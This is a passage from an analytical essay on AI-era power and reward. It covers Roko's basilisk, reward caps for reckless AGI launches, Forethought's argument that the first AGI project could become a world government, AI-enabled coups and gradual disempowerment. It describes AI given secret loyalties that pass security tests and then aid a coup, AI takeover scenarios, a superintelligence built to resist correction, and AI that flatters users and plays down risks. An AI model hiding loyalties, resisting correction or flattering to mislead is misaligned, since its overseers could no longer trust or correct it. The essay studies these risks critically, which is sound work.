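Launching is worth more to her than standing aside when 0.10*R* is greater than 0.05*b*, which means the extra reward *R* must be more than half the ordinary share *b*. If *b* is 100 and *R* is 60, launching gives her a 10% chance of 160, worth 16, while standing aside gives her a 15% chance of 100, worth 15. She therefore launches, which raises the chance of catastrophe from 85% to 90%.

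Larger rewards make much worse gambles attractive. If *R* is ten times *b*, she does better by launching whenever her chance of success is above about 1.4% (15% divided by 11), so she would give up most of humanity's chance of survival to get the credit herself.

These figures measure what the resources are worth to her. Someone who only wants a long and comfortable life might have little use for a second galaxy, so *R* could be small even if the resources were vast. If she also cares about other people, and their survival is worth *w* to her no matter who saves them, she launches only when *R* is greater than half of *b* + *w*. The reader was most worried about people who are selfish, reckless and power-hungry, especially if they want a future that most others don't.

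The reader tentatively suggested a fairly low cap on rewards, so that someone who saved the world might get about as much as anyone in the top percentile of helpfulness. In this example, keeping *R* below half of *b* removes the selfish reason to launch. But if the other group's chance were only 11%, *R* would have to stay below a tenth of *b*. Any cap above zero leaves some bad gambles selfishly worth taking, but with a low cap, those gambles reduce the chance of survival only slightly.

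A cap also offers little to someone who would have to make a huge sacrifice to save the world. And it can't stop a developer who overestimates her own chance of success. If she wrongly believes it is 20%, she will launch even with no extra reward.

The adjudicator could instead reward her for standing aside. If she received the same *R* for letting the better group go ahead, standing aside would always be worth more, because it would give her a 15% chance of the same total instead of a 10% chance. But the adjudicator would then have to distinguish her from everyone else who claimed they could have launched a superintelligence and chose not to.

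People who set up the scheme face a similar temptation. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* points out that the founders of an impact market may hope to sell the credit for founding it, but won't lose a comparable amount if the market does harm. It recommends that funders pay for such work only in advance. By the same reasoning, an adjudicator shouldn't reward anyone for having helped to appoint it.

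### Why adding punishment would be worse

An adjudicator could punish the developer for a reckless launch only if the launch happened to work. Because there would be survivors in only one case in ten, it would have to impose a loss of 500 in that case to give her an expected loss of 50.

If a developer cared only about her own share, the threat of losing everything she owned would deter her. It might not deter a developer who launched AGI so that her values would shape the future, because she would achieve that even if she ended up with nothing. To deter her, the adjudicator might have to threaten something worse than death. Hubinger's reader concluded that if correct incentives were all that mattered, it would be hard to avoid some chance of a "hell" for people who had been reckless with AGI. The reader saw this as a problem with seeking perfect incentives, and thought a cap on punishment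 might be a better compromise.

Such a punishment would make the adjudicator's mistakes much more serious, because a developer wrongly found reckless could suffer horribly. People who had already taken reckless risks would also have a strong reason to prevent the adjudicator from ever existing, even if it would be good for everyone else. Another reader answered that nobody should ever calculate how to make things as bad as possible for someone else, a principle from a work of fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who founded LessWrong.

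### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described a future AI that would use threats to make people help create it. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument supposedly put people in danger.

*Roko's basilisk*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, explains the argument with an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Alice knows Bob's source code and is certain that he will exist one day. The code makes Bob do things she likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. She seems to have a reason to leave the money even though Bob doesn't exist yet.

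Roko put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. Because it would do so much good, it would want people to create it as soon as possible, and it might commit itself to punishing everyone who knew about threats to humanity's survival but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. It would particularly target people who had thought about the argument, because they would be better able to predict its behaviour. Roko called this unjust. He meant the argument as a reason not to build a powerful AI that pursued humanity's extrapolated wishes in a utilitarian way.

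Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. Roko had mentioned that someone was having terrible nightmares about the idea. LessWrong's users generally didn't accept the argument, as Rob Bensinger explains in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, but the ban attracted attention and led many outsiders to conclude that they did. Yudkowsky later wrote that he had never thought Roko was right. He had feared that somebody might find a version of the argument that worked, and he saw no benefit in exposing people to it. RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* quotes him calling the deletion "a huge mistake".

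The main reason to reject the argument is that the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat. The threat was meant to help bring the AI into existence, which has already happened by the time the AI can act on it. Torturing someone who gave 5% of her income instead of all of it would use up resources without making the AI arrive any earlier.

That objection relies on causal reasoning, and Yudkowsky accepts that people who prefer the newer theories need a further argument. He adds that the AI would do best if people believed the threat and it never had to carry it out. To rule out a bluff, people would need to understand in detail how the AI makes decisions. He thinks nobody on Earth knows enough to be blackmailed this way, even if they tried, and he sees no reason why anyone would try.

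*Functional Decision Theory* gives a reason to refuse even if the blackmailer can predict the victim. An agent called Fiona receives a letter demanding $1,000. She compares what would happen if her way of making decisions led her to pay with what would happen if it led her to refuse. In the second case, the blackmailer would have predicted her refusal and never written. So she refuses, even though she has already received the letter. This wouldn't protect her from someone who sent the same letter to everybody without trying to predict how they would respond. According to the LessWrong article, nobody has yet worked out formally how to rule out blackmail either.

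Some of these objections also count against expecting a reward. An AI that would rather bluff than punish would presumably also bluff about rewards, and people know no more about how it would decide on them. But survivors might reward people out of gratitude, or because they had promised to. The researcher also gains nothing by ignoring an offer she would like to accept, whereas Alice benefits if others know that she ignores threats.

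The basilisk resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as if God exists because they would lose little if wrong and gain heaven if right. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* notes that both assume a vengeful, all-powerful being. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as an example of implicit religion, in which people who think of themselves as secular return to religious ideas.

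A related puzzle, Pascal's mugging, replaces the infinite stakes with very large ones. Suppose a stranger threatens someone with a harm equivalent to losing a quadrillion dollars. Even if the chance that he can do it is one in a trillion, the expected loss is $1,000, so paying him $500 seems worthwhile. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI might want to change its own goals to become immune to such threats.

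The usual objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, who might want opposite things. The objection works at least as well against Roko's basilisk. An AI that punishes people for helping to create it is no harder to imagine than one that punishes them for failing to, and without evidence favouring one over the other, neither gives anyone a reason to act. Roko's AI would punish people for giving up on trying to save the world, but Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, wrote on her blog that she had come to believe unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she persisted.

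The Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the Zizians as linked to six deaths, and authorities call LaSota the group's apparent leader. As of November 2026, prosecutors had not charged LaSota over the deaths, and she had pleaded not guilty in a federal weapons case, according to Moise's *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare* (2026). The group also had radical beliefs about veganism and gender identity, so the deaths are poor evidence of how fear of a future AI affects people.

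Unlike God in Pascal's wager, the basilisk would exist only if people built it, and people who ignored the threat would have no reason to build an AI that punishes anyone. The danger is more realistic if some people want such an AI. A political faction could design one to punish everyone who had refused to help, and others might join because they feared the faction would win. The AI would carry out the threat because its designers had given it that goal, even if it gained nothing by doing so.

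### People who claim to speak for the judge

Nobody can ask a future AI what it will reward or punish, so people who expect its verdict have to work this out for themselves or trust someone who claims to know.

Anthony Levandowski, who co-founded Google's self-driving car programme, registered a church called Way of the Future in 2015 to promote "a Godhead based on artificial intelligence". According to The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence*, he would act as its mouthpiece until AI was ready to lead. The bylaws he drafted in 2017 kept him in charge unless he resigned or died. Eternity News' *One robot to rule us all* quotes the church's manifesto, which suggested that machines might need to know "who is friendly to their cause and who is not". Levandowski also suggested that people's behaviour might determine whether machines treated them as pets or livestock.

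The anthropologist Webb Keane told The Revealer he was troubled that Levandowski had made his own voice equivalent to the AI god's by appointing himself its messenger, and that he had hinted at consequences for people who opposed the church. Followers who believed him on both points would have had trouble arguing with him, because any disagreement could count against them later.

Way of the Future never had much power to abuse. Its tax filings showed no activity from 2015 to 2017, and Levandowski later closed it. When he revived it in 2023, he claimed a congregation of a couple of thousand people, but The Revealer found little trace of it online beyond a Reddit group with 342 members.

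An AI company would be in a stronger position to make similar claims. It could tell engineers that the adjudicator will reward whoever helps to build it soonest, and critics that it will remember who delayed it. The company would benefit immediately from the engineers' extra work and the critics' silence, while nobody could check the claim until the AI existed. Outsiders could reasonably ask the company to put the promised rewards in a contract. They could also point out that the verdict a spokesman predicts might go against him. The Revealer, for example, observes that an AI god might disapprove of Levandowski because he delayed its arrival by closing his church.

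## How whoever builds the first superintelligence could come to rule

A company that builds the adjudicator can decide what it rewards, while one that only claims to know what a future adjudicator will reward can only try to persuade people. If the AI is also far more powerful than anything else in the world, the company that built it may not need anyone's consent to make the AI's verdicts final.

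*AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government, even if nobody intended it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, shared the note in January as work in progress, and its author doesn't currently plan to take the research further. The note treats world government as one possibility among several. AI progress might instead hit bottlenecks that let competitors catch up, a misaligned AI might take over, or countries might coordinate a sensible response.

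### From a lead in AI to control of the world

The argument depends on alignment working, because a project can rule through its AGI only if the AGI does what the project wants. The project then has to decide what to align the AGI to. It could write a constitution, as Anthropic did for Claude, but no constitution gives clear guidance in every case, and the project will sometimes want to change it. The most obvious arrangement is for the project's governing board to make the final decision on unclear cases and on changes to the constitution. The board would then control the AGI and whatever systems the project builds later.

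The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and these do the research faster still. Forethought expects a large enough explosion to turn AGI into superintelligence quickly. A project slightly ahead of its rivals could then become far more capable than they are. Suppose a single number could measure an AI's capability. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leading project's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

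A lead in technology and other resources becomes a decisive strategic advantage when it is large enough to allow complete world domination. Forethought suggests that a project with superintelligence might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. The project might also seize resources in space and use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Forethought admits that this is speculative.

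The project could still choose to give the power back, but nobody could force it to. It could publish its model, or give political leaders the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes less dramatic ways to turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. A company or country in the lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence while it lasted to shape regulations in its favour. Cyberattacks would be especially tempting, because the attacker could take control of a country's military power as well as disable it.

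How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts and how much of it the project can manage without outsiders. Duration matters because a rival can go through the same explosion later. Suppose capability doubles every month for three months and then stops growing. The leader is then eight times as capable as when it started. If the rival begins its own explosion three months after the leader's ends, it catches up nine months after the leader began. The leader then loses its advantage unless it has used those nine months to stop the rival. If the explosion depends on another country's chips, that country can interrupt it. Forethought says nobody yet knows how fast, sustained and concentrated an explosion would be, but that the evidence doesn't rule out an extreme one.

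### What could break the chain

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that concentrated power alone doesn't show that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either also has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. In Forethought's argument, whether they would fail depends a lot on who runs the project.

Of the possible builders of the first superintelligence, a private company is the least likely to end up ruling. Its government starts with far more physical force, can monitor the company, and can take control of it, or threaten to, once it looks too powerful.

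That would leave the government in charge of the AI. Other countries might still restrain that government by threatening war, or by withholding components needed to make advanced chips, until it shared the model's weights. They would have to be willing to risk a war, and to notice the danger early, since a country that can disarm every other military has little reason to fear threats.

A group of governments working together would be harder to restrain. It would have more force than any one member, it could include every country in the chip supply chain, and it would leave fewer hostile countries outside.

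In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) are more sceptical that anyone could gain this much power. They point out that no institution in history has had uncontested military and economic dominance. Elections, separated powers and individual rights help prevent such dominance, and they see no obvious path to it from AGI developed in liberal democracies. In particular, they doubt that many groups with different values would agree to give one institution permanent authority.

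That is a good reason to doubt that the world would vote for an AI adjudicator, but a weaker reply to Forethought's scenario, in which a project gets its power from a technological lead and needs nobody's agreement. Goldstein and Salib also argue that if one company owned all the AI labour, a democracy could easily expropriate it and share out the proceeds. The democracy probably could, if it acted while the state was still stronger than the company.

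### Who can rewrite the adjudicator's instructions

Suppose a company gets through all these steps, and its board asks the superintelligence to divide the world's wealth. The AI finds the facts honestly and gets the arithmetic right. It concludes that an official who delayed one of the company's earlier launches by six months deserves a large share. That delay cost the company a fortune, so the board amends the instructions to count every delay as a harm. The AI recalculates and gives the official nothing. It is still impartial in the sense that it has applied the same rule to everyone.

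Legislatures also change the rules that judges apply, but they are rarely a party to the case, whereas the board would be a claimant itself. The board might not need to amend the rules, because if the AI's instructions require it to refer unclear cases to the board, the board can leave a rule vague and decide the cases it cares about.

The people with the formal right to change an AI's instructions may not be the ones who control those instructions. Forethought expects a company to align its AGI either to the chief executive or to the company's system of governance. It thinks aligning the AGI to the chief executive would probably lead to autocracy. If the AGI were aligned to the governance system, the chief executive might still outwit the board and largest shareholders, collude with them or start ignoring them once AGI exists. Even if everyone followed the rules, ultimate authority would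 rest with the largest shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. If the AI judged people's claims, whether they got a fair hearing would depend partly on who could change its instructions and whether anyone else would find out.

### Seizing power without soldiers or staff

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close parliament needs soldiers to surround it and officials to keep the government running. If enough of them refuse, he fails. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI could remove this check by doing the soldiers' and officials' work. A very small group, or even one person, might then be able to seize power in an established democracy.

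Someone could use advanced AI to seize power in several ways. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. The leader of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves. A secret loyalty would be particularly dangerous in an AI adjudicator. The official knows what to object to when a board amends the rule openly, but he might never learn that the AI was favouring its maker.

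Disobedience has mattered in wars as well as coups. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for the same kind of refusal. The paper predicts that military leaders will replace human operators anyway, because AI will be faster and perhaps cheaper, and a commander who rejected it might look irresponsible. It suggests, among other measures, that each country insist that its adversaries keep humans in control.

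Developers could train military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and it might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. But copies of one model would probably all respond to an order the same way, unlike soldiers, who each make up their own minds. Whoever wrote the model's instructions would have decided in advance which orders the copies would refuse.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that people worry too much about whether humans will control AI and too little about "who controls those who control the AI". Elites have depended on the rest of the population for labour, innovation and military strength. If AI and robots supply all three, elites have less reason to pay for public education or to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

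Goldstein and Salib reply that a state would still depend on its citizens if they owned the AI and paid taxes on what it produced, because the citizens could threaten to stop production, much as workers go on strike. Goldstein and Salib contrast this with a Gulf state that owns its oil and needs few citizens to extract it. The reply is convincing where ownership is private and widespread, but a government that built the first superintelligence itself would be more like the Gulf state. Goldstein and Salib also suggest that AI agents might have goals of their own and come into conflict with the leaders who rely on them.

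The risk of losing power to the AI would restrain a would-be dictator, though that isn't reassuring. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and can't easily use humans to keep it under control. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, he would have made it much easier for the AI to take power for itself.

### Whether superintelligence would end liberal democracy

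*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026) argues that it makes little difference whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. Liberal democracy needs a balance of power in which no individual can do too much damage, and whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition. In the essay's example, DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first one, and the head of the programme decides to seize power. The superintelligence would defeat the army if the president sent it to capture the data centres, and DARPA would refuse an order from Congress to hand over control, so democracy would survive only if the head of the programme allowed it to.

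The essay describes two ways this might be avoided. In the first, AI progresses slowly, control of it is widely distributed at every stage, and no new generation is strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. This would be difficult, because the best models need supercomputers and their developers have good reasons not to share the models. Sharing them would also make misuse easier.

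The other option is to build a superintelligence that protects democracy and refuses any order to violate people's liberties. It would have to resist correction on this one point, so if its designers defined liberty badly, they couldn't fix the mistake. It could also prevent people from adopting a better form of government that nobody has thought of yet. A LessWrong user replying to *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* suggested first building an AI researcher that accepts correction, then asking it to design the AI that doesn't. Another user answered that this just moves the problem, because people would also have to trust the AI researcher.

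The most detailed criticism, in a comment on the essay, is that dozens of serious competitors are racing in rival countries, so a messy struggle looks more likely than a monopoly. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't use it to establish stable governments. Nuclear weapons didn't lead inevitably to authoritarian rule, though people might once have expected them to. Staff who think their director is seizing power illegitimately may leak or sabotage his plans.

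Most of these examples assume that people are still needed. The Americans in Afghanistan needed Afghan officials and police, while a superintelligence might be able to supply its own. A country with a nuclear bomb can destroy a city but still needs people to run one. The director's staff can sabotage his plans only if he still relies on staff to carry them out. The number of competitors is a better objection, but it holds only if the leader can't pull far ahead of them.

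The same critic asked what sort of AI the essay describes. If it is a godlike system that can do more than the whole United States, it may be 5 to 15 years away, and democracies have time to adapt. If it is more like a country of geniuses in a data centre, it still needs electricity and people from the country around it, which can cut off both. This seems the best reply to the DARPA example, which skips the steps between the superintelligence existing and defeating an army. The essay would have to show that the AI could get its own power supply and factories before the government acted. The essay already counts slow progress as a way to avoid this outcome, so the two sides disagree mainly about speed, and "by strong default" is too strong while the speed of progress remains so uncertain.

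Other readers doubted that the director would try. One thought DARPA would voluntarily give control to the US government, or that the government would step in first, and noted that Oppenheimer didn't use the atomic bomb to take over. But this reader, who isn't American, worried about what would happen next, because more than 95% of the world's people aren't American and would have no say in it.

### The case for giving control to a few

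If the first powerful AIs follow instructions, someone has to give those instructions. In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), Seth Herd argues that control by a few might be safer, while a LessWrong user called cousin_it argues for spreading control widely. They spent about a month privately revising their statements in response to each other, and published them when neither wanted to change anything further.

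Herd's argument is partly psychological. He thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have behaved badly largely because they were competing for power and afraid of losing it. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear, could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself, and could get honest advice whenever he asked. Herd concludes that secure power "probably purifies", so a fairly decent person would become better over time. He still sees a 1–10% chance of a truly horrible outcome if one of the people most likely to gain control does so, and stresses that he is very unsure.

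Cousin_it replies that subjects have usually suffered more when their rulers had more power over them. King Leopold II treated Belgians well while brutalising the Congolese. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and that didn't protect them. This weakens a reply Herd might make, that Leopold wanted rubber and a ruler with superintelligence would have no such need. A ruler with resources to spare might also prefer to spend them on new creatures he likes better than people. Cousin_it doesn't expect honest advice to help, because rulers tend to want advisers who agree with them and would choose an AI that did the same.

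No ruler has ever had secure power, so we can't tell from history whether it improves people. Herd can therefore set aside the bad examples from history, but he has only indirect evidence from psychology. One critic of his longer essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, compares his argument to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The critic thinks people who hurt others for small gains are simply bad, and that giving them everything they want won't change that. Herd answers that most powerful people have more empathy than sadism, and that this is enough for a good future on average.

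Another reader of the debate suggests that a three-year-old who got whatever he asked an AI for and never faced a challenge probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself, and that an adult with unlimited power might not either. Herd says the ruler's values don't have to improve, because a ruler who cares about other people's welfare even slightly more than he wants them to suffer can tell his AI to make their lives better.

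This wouldn't make the AI a fair judge, even if it made the world comfortable. A ruler could give everyone a mansion and still have the AI rule against the one researcher who had called him a tyrant, and she would have nobody to appeal to.

Herd also argues that spreading control would be worse. An AI that can invent weapons or build a stronger AI is, in his words, "like a gun that can turn into a nuke". If millions of people had one, somebody would eventually use it. Preventing this would take constant surveillance of everyone, and whoever ran the surveillance would have the concentrated power that spreading control was supposed to avoid. Cousin_it thinks defences will improve along with weapons, so that someone else's AI could cure a virus made in a basement and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone.

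The more people control powerful AIs, the more safety depends on those defences. Suppose each controller has an independent 1% chance of trying to conquer or destroy everyone else. If every attempt succeeds, the chance of disaster is 1% with one controller and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, with a hundred. For a hundred controllers to be as safe as one, the defences would have to stop about 99 in every 100 attempts. If ruthless people are better at getting power, a sole ruler might have a higher chance of trying, say 10%, and then stopping about nine in ten attempts would be enough. With a million controllers, the defences would have to be almost perfect.

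The calculation supports Herd's view if one successful attack could end everything, and cousin_it's if most attacks would fail or do limited damage. It leaves out the risk that the AI itself is misaligned. Herd says he would be undecided between the two options without that risk, but he thinks it grows as more people race to build more powerful systems.

Herd and cousin_it would both rather not build superintelligence at all, or would build one that acted on human values instead of obeying particular people. Herd came to think their points were compatible, since cousin_it was mainly warning against rule by an elite, while Herd's own main concern was giving everyone an AI that could take over the world.

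Voluntary restraint looks less dependable if, as Herd expects, even good people would overcome their scruples about taking power when a trustworthy AGI told them that everyone might die otherwise. The DARPA director might therefore refuse to hand over control because he sincerely believed he was saving the world. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, provided its members couldn't gain by fighting each other. Roughly averaging their wishes would remove most of the risk of one terrible person shaping the future.

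### Forethought's remedies

Forethought also wants several parties to share control, but it wants those parties to be governments. It holds its recommendations weakly, and says only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes them more attractive, not that they are best overall.

The paper argues that it would be better for a government to lead the first AGI project than a company, because democracies have experience of governing political power and companies don't. It also predicts that a government would take over a successful private project anyway, probably in a hurry and without involving other countries. It argues for involving several governments rather than one, so that if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it.

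Forethought's proposals would make a world government less like a dictatorship, but they could also make one more likely. By Forethought's account, a company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, and a group of governments is the hardest to restrain. The proposals make most sense to someone who already thinks the first AGI project will probably end up in charge.

Forethought would limit the group to democracies. It doubts that the United States would give up enough power for a global democracy, and worries that pushing for one could lead the country to act alone. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

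Forethought also argues that expanding representation from hundreds of millions of people to all 8 billion would add relatively little moral diversity. That step multiplies the number of people represented by only about ten, while going from one ruler to a group that represents 100 million people multiplies it by 100 million. This may be a reasonable way to count the variety of moral views, but it is a poor measure of fairness, because the girl in Azerbaijan bears the same risk as everyone else and could be among the billions left out.

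Within the group, countries would have fixed votes weighted roughly by population. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could gain control by creating digital citizens. For example, in a group of two countries with 300 million and 100 million people, the smaller could raise its share of the votes from 25% to about 91% by adding 2.9 billion digital citizens. Fixed weights would keep its share at 25%, but if the digital citizens deserved a vote, most of the population would be badly underrepresented. Forethought acknowledges this tension and would make the arrangement temporary, so that members could renegotiate it with advice from AI.

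Goldstein and Salib see the same danger within a single democracy, where whoever could afford the most computing power could create the most voters. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, or capping AIs' total share of the vote.

Countries outside the group would get major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project wouldn't violate their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the model's weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, which would leave many of them relying on promises.

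It isn't clear what would make the promises credible. Goldstein and Salib describe a similar problem in the history of democracy, drawing on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When a revolution threatens, the rich can promise to share their wealth, but the poor expect them to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote solves this, because they can then enforce the promise themselves. Outsiders to an AGI project would have no vote, and if the project included the whole chip supply chain, they couldn't cut off its chips either. They could bargain hard while they still posed a threat to the project, but after that they would depend on its goodwill.

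## How public decisions could pass to AI through ordinary delegation

An AI adjudicator could also gain its authority without anyone seizing power. Suppose a government lets an AI check benefit claims because it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. A few years later the AI decides the claims, then tax disputes, then public contracts. The clerks retire and the government hires no one to replace them. By the time a superintelligence exists and someone has to divide the world's new wealth, the government routinely asks an AI to decide.

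*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without an AI gaining it. In the paper's example, a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook. Likewise, a government that has replaced its clerks with AI may be unable to change how it pays benefits, even if the AI has no aims of its own.

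### Why governments and companies serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society this way, even without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or an AI plotting to take over. Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies and states broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that the systems can't run without people. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and she can pay for it because she earns a wage too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to workers for over a century.

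States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, said in an interview that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". For example, a government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

Suppose taxes on human work supply 80% of a government's revenue. If half the workers strike, the government loses 40% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 95% of the revenue and workers 5%, the same strike costs the government 2.5%. Citizens can still vote, but if the government ignored the result, a strike in protest would cost it much less than before.

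Public decisions could pass to AI without anyone planning it. A company that has people check every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human analysts may fall behind its rivals. Heads of government would also find AI officials appealing because, if someone can control them, they don't take bribes or build up a following. People's expectations about AI can be enough to start the process. A student who thinks AI will soon do all the accounting won't train as an accountant, and a shortage of accountants makes it harder to do without the AI.

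Protecting people from poverty can give the government more power over them. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income, nobody needs to be poor, but people then depend on the government for their living. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the government would gain this economic leverage over its citizens just as they lost theirs, because it would no longer depend on them.

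In the milder outcome, called relative disempowerment, people might be richer and safer than today. Suppose they start out with all the income in the economy. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, they would be twice as rich but have only 2% of the total. There would still be elections, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

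That 2% might not stay comfortable. Kulveit and colleagues describe what they call absolute disempowerment, in which AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so even necessities become hard to afford. Laws might become so complex that nobody could follow them without AI help. The nurse who kept a hospital running could still submit a claim for a share of the wealth, but the government would lose nothing by ignoring her.

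### Whether everyone would lose power or only most people

The main objection is that some people would still be in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, agrees that people would stop earning wages. It argues that all income would then go to the human owners of capital, unless AIs earned wages, which people could tax. The leaders of the main countries and AI companies would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and since there are only a few dozen such leaders, they should be able to agree on how to prevent it. Most people might lose their influence, but to a small human elite rather than to AIs.

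The notes include a guess that every human losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In a reply posted below the notes, Kulveit argues that formal power often stops being real power. Britain's tax office is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Kings once had a lot of say over customs duties and could spend the revenue, but they now have little say over either. Owners might lose real power in the same way, because property rights are only as reliable as the state that enforces them. Another participant added that owners may not even be able to buy the right assets. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

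Kulveit also expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution rather than the person at the top, because AIs loyal to the US president would make the country a personal dictatorship, which officials and citizens would both resist. But if the AIs that run the government are loyal to it as a whole, no particular human controls them, and officials end up approving whatever the AIs propose. The notes' author asked why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the AIs' goals.

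Another reader thought the example of the kings supported the opposite conclusion. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. Later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. By analogy, AIs would take over a few countries violently and the rest would surrender, which is closer to an ordinary AI takeover. This objection seems right. The tax office shows that a title can outlast the power it once carried, but not that the power can be lost without anyone noticing.

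Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit means an AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that an AI carrying out humanity's extrapolated wishes would avoid the problem. Even with the first, weaker kind of alignment, the notes' author would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

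They also disagree about how strongly competition would push people out of decision-making. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps human directors and grows by 8%. After 50 years the first is about 2.5 times as large, but the second is still a significant company. If the growth rates are 20% and 10%, the first is about 78 times as large, and the human directors hardly matter. According to the notes, the paper is too abstract for readers to judge how strong the pressure would be, and the disagreement is hard to settle without numbers like these.

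The notes describe a scenario in which everyone loses. About 20 leading AI companies operate in several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, so companies gradually stop offering blunter AI. To keep up with their neighbours, people have to use AI systems that do a little for them but spend more than 99% of the resources on the systems' own worthless projects. Few people object, because their AI tells them that everything is fine. The author found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI would have to stay slightly misaligned for years even though people could set millions of AI researchers to work on fixing it.

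It may make little difference to the nurse whether a few people rule or nobody does, since she isn't needed in either case. It matters more to anyone trying to prevent the outcome. If a small elite is gaining power, other people can identify its members and bargain with them or vote them out while they still depend on others. If power is passing to institutions that no person controls, replacing the people at the top won't help much.

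In November 2026 the AI executive Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society to AI. Others doubt that losing power would be bad. One argument is that people are selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Commenting on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence because of the industrial revolution and that people generally don't regret this. But an aristocrat who lost his estate could become a lawyer, whereas people would have no other way to make themselves useful if AI did everything better. Kulveit and colleagues use the same history to warn anyone relying on shares for security, since English landowners also started out with most of the wealth.

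### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios because every feedback loop in them makes things worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people notice what is happening, argue about it, form movements and sometimes reverse it.

People also react to what they expect. A bank with sound finances can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take everyone's job could cause strikes, bans or violence well before any AI could do those jobs. Jedlička calls such a break in society a "social singularity", and he thinks some of the most serious disruption may come from people expecting advanced AI, as well as from the technology itself.

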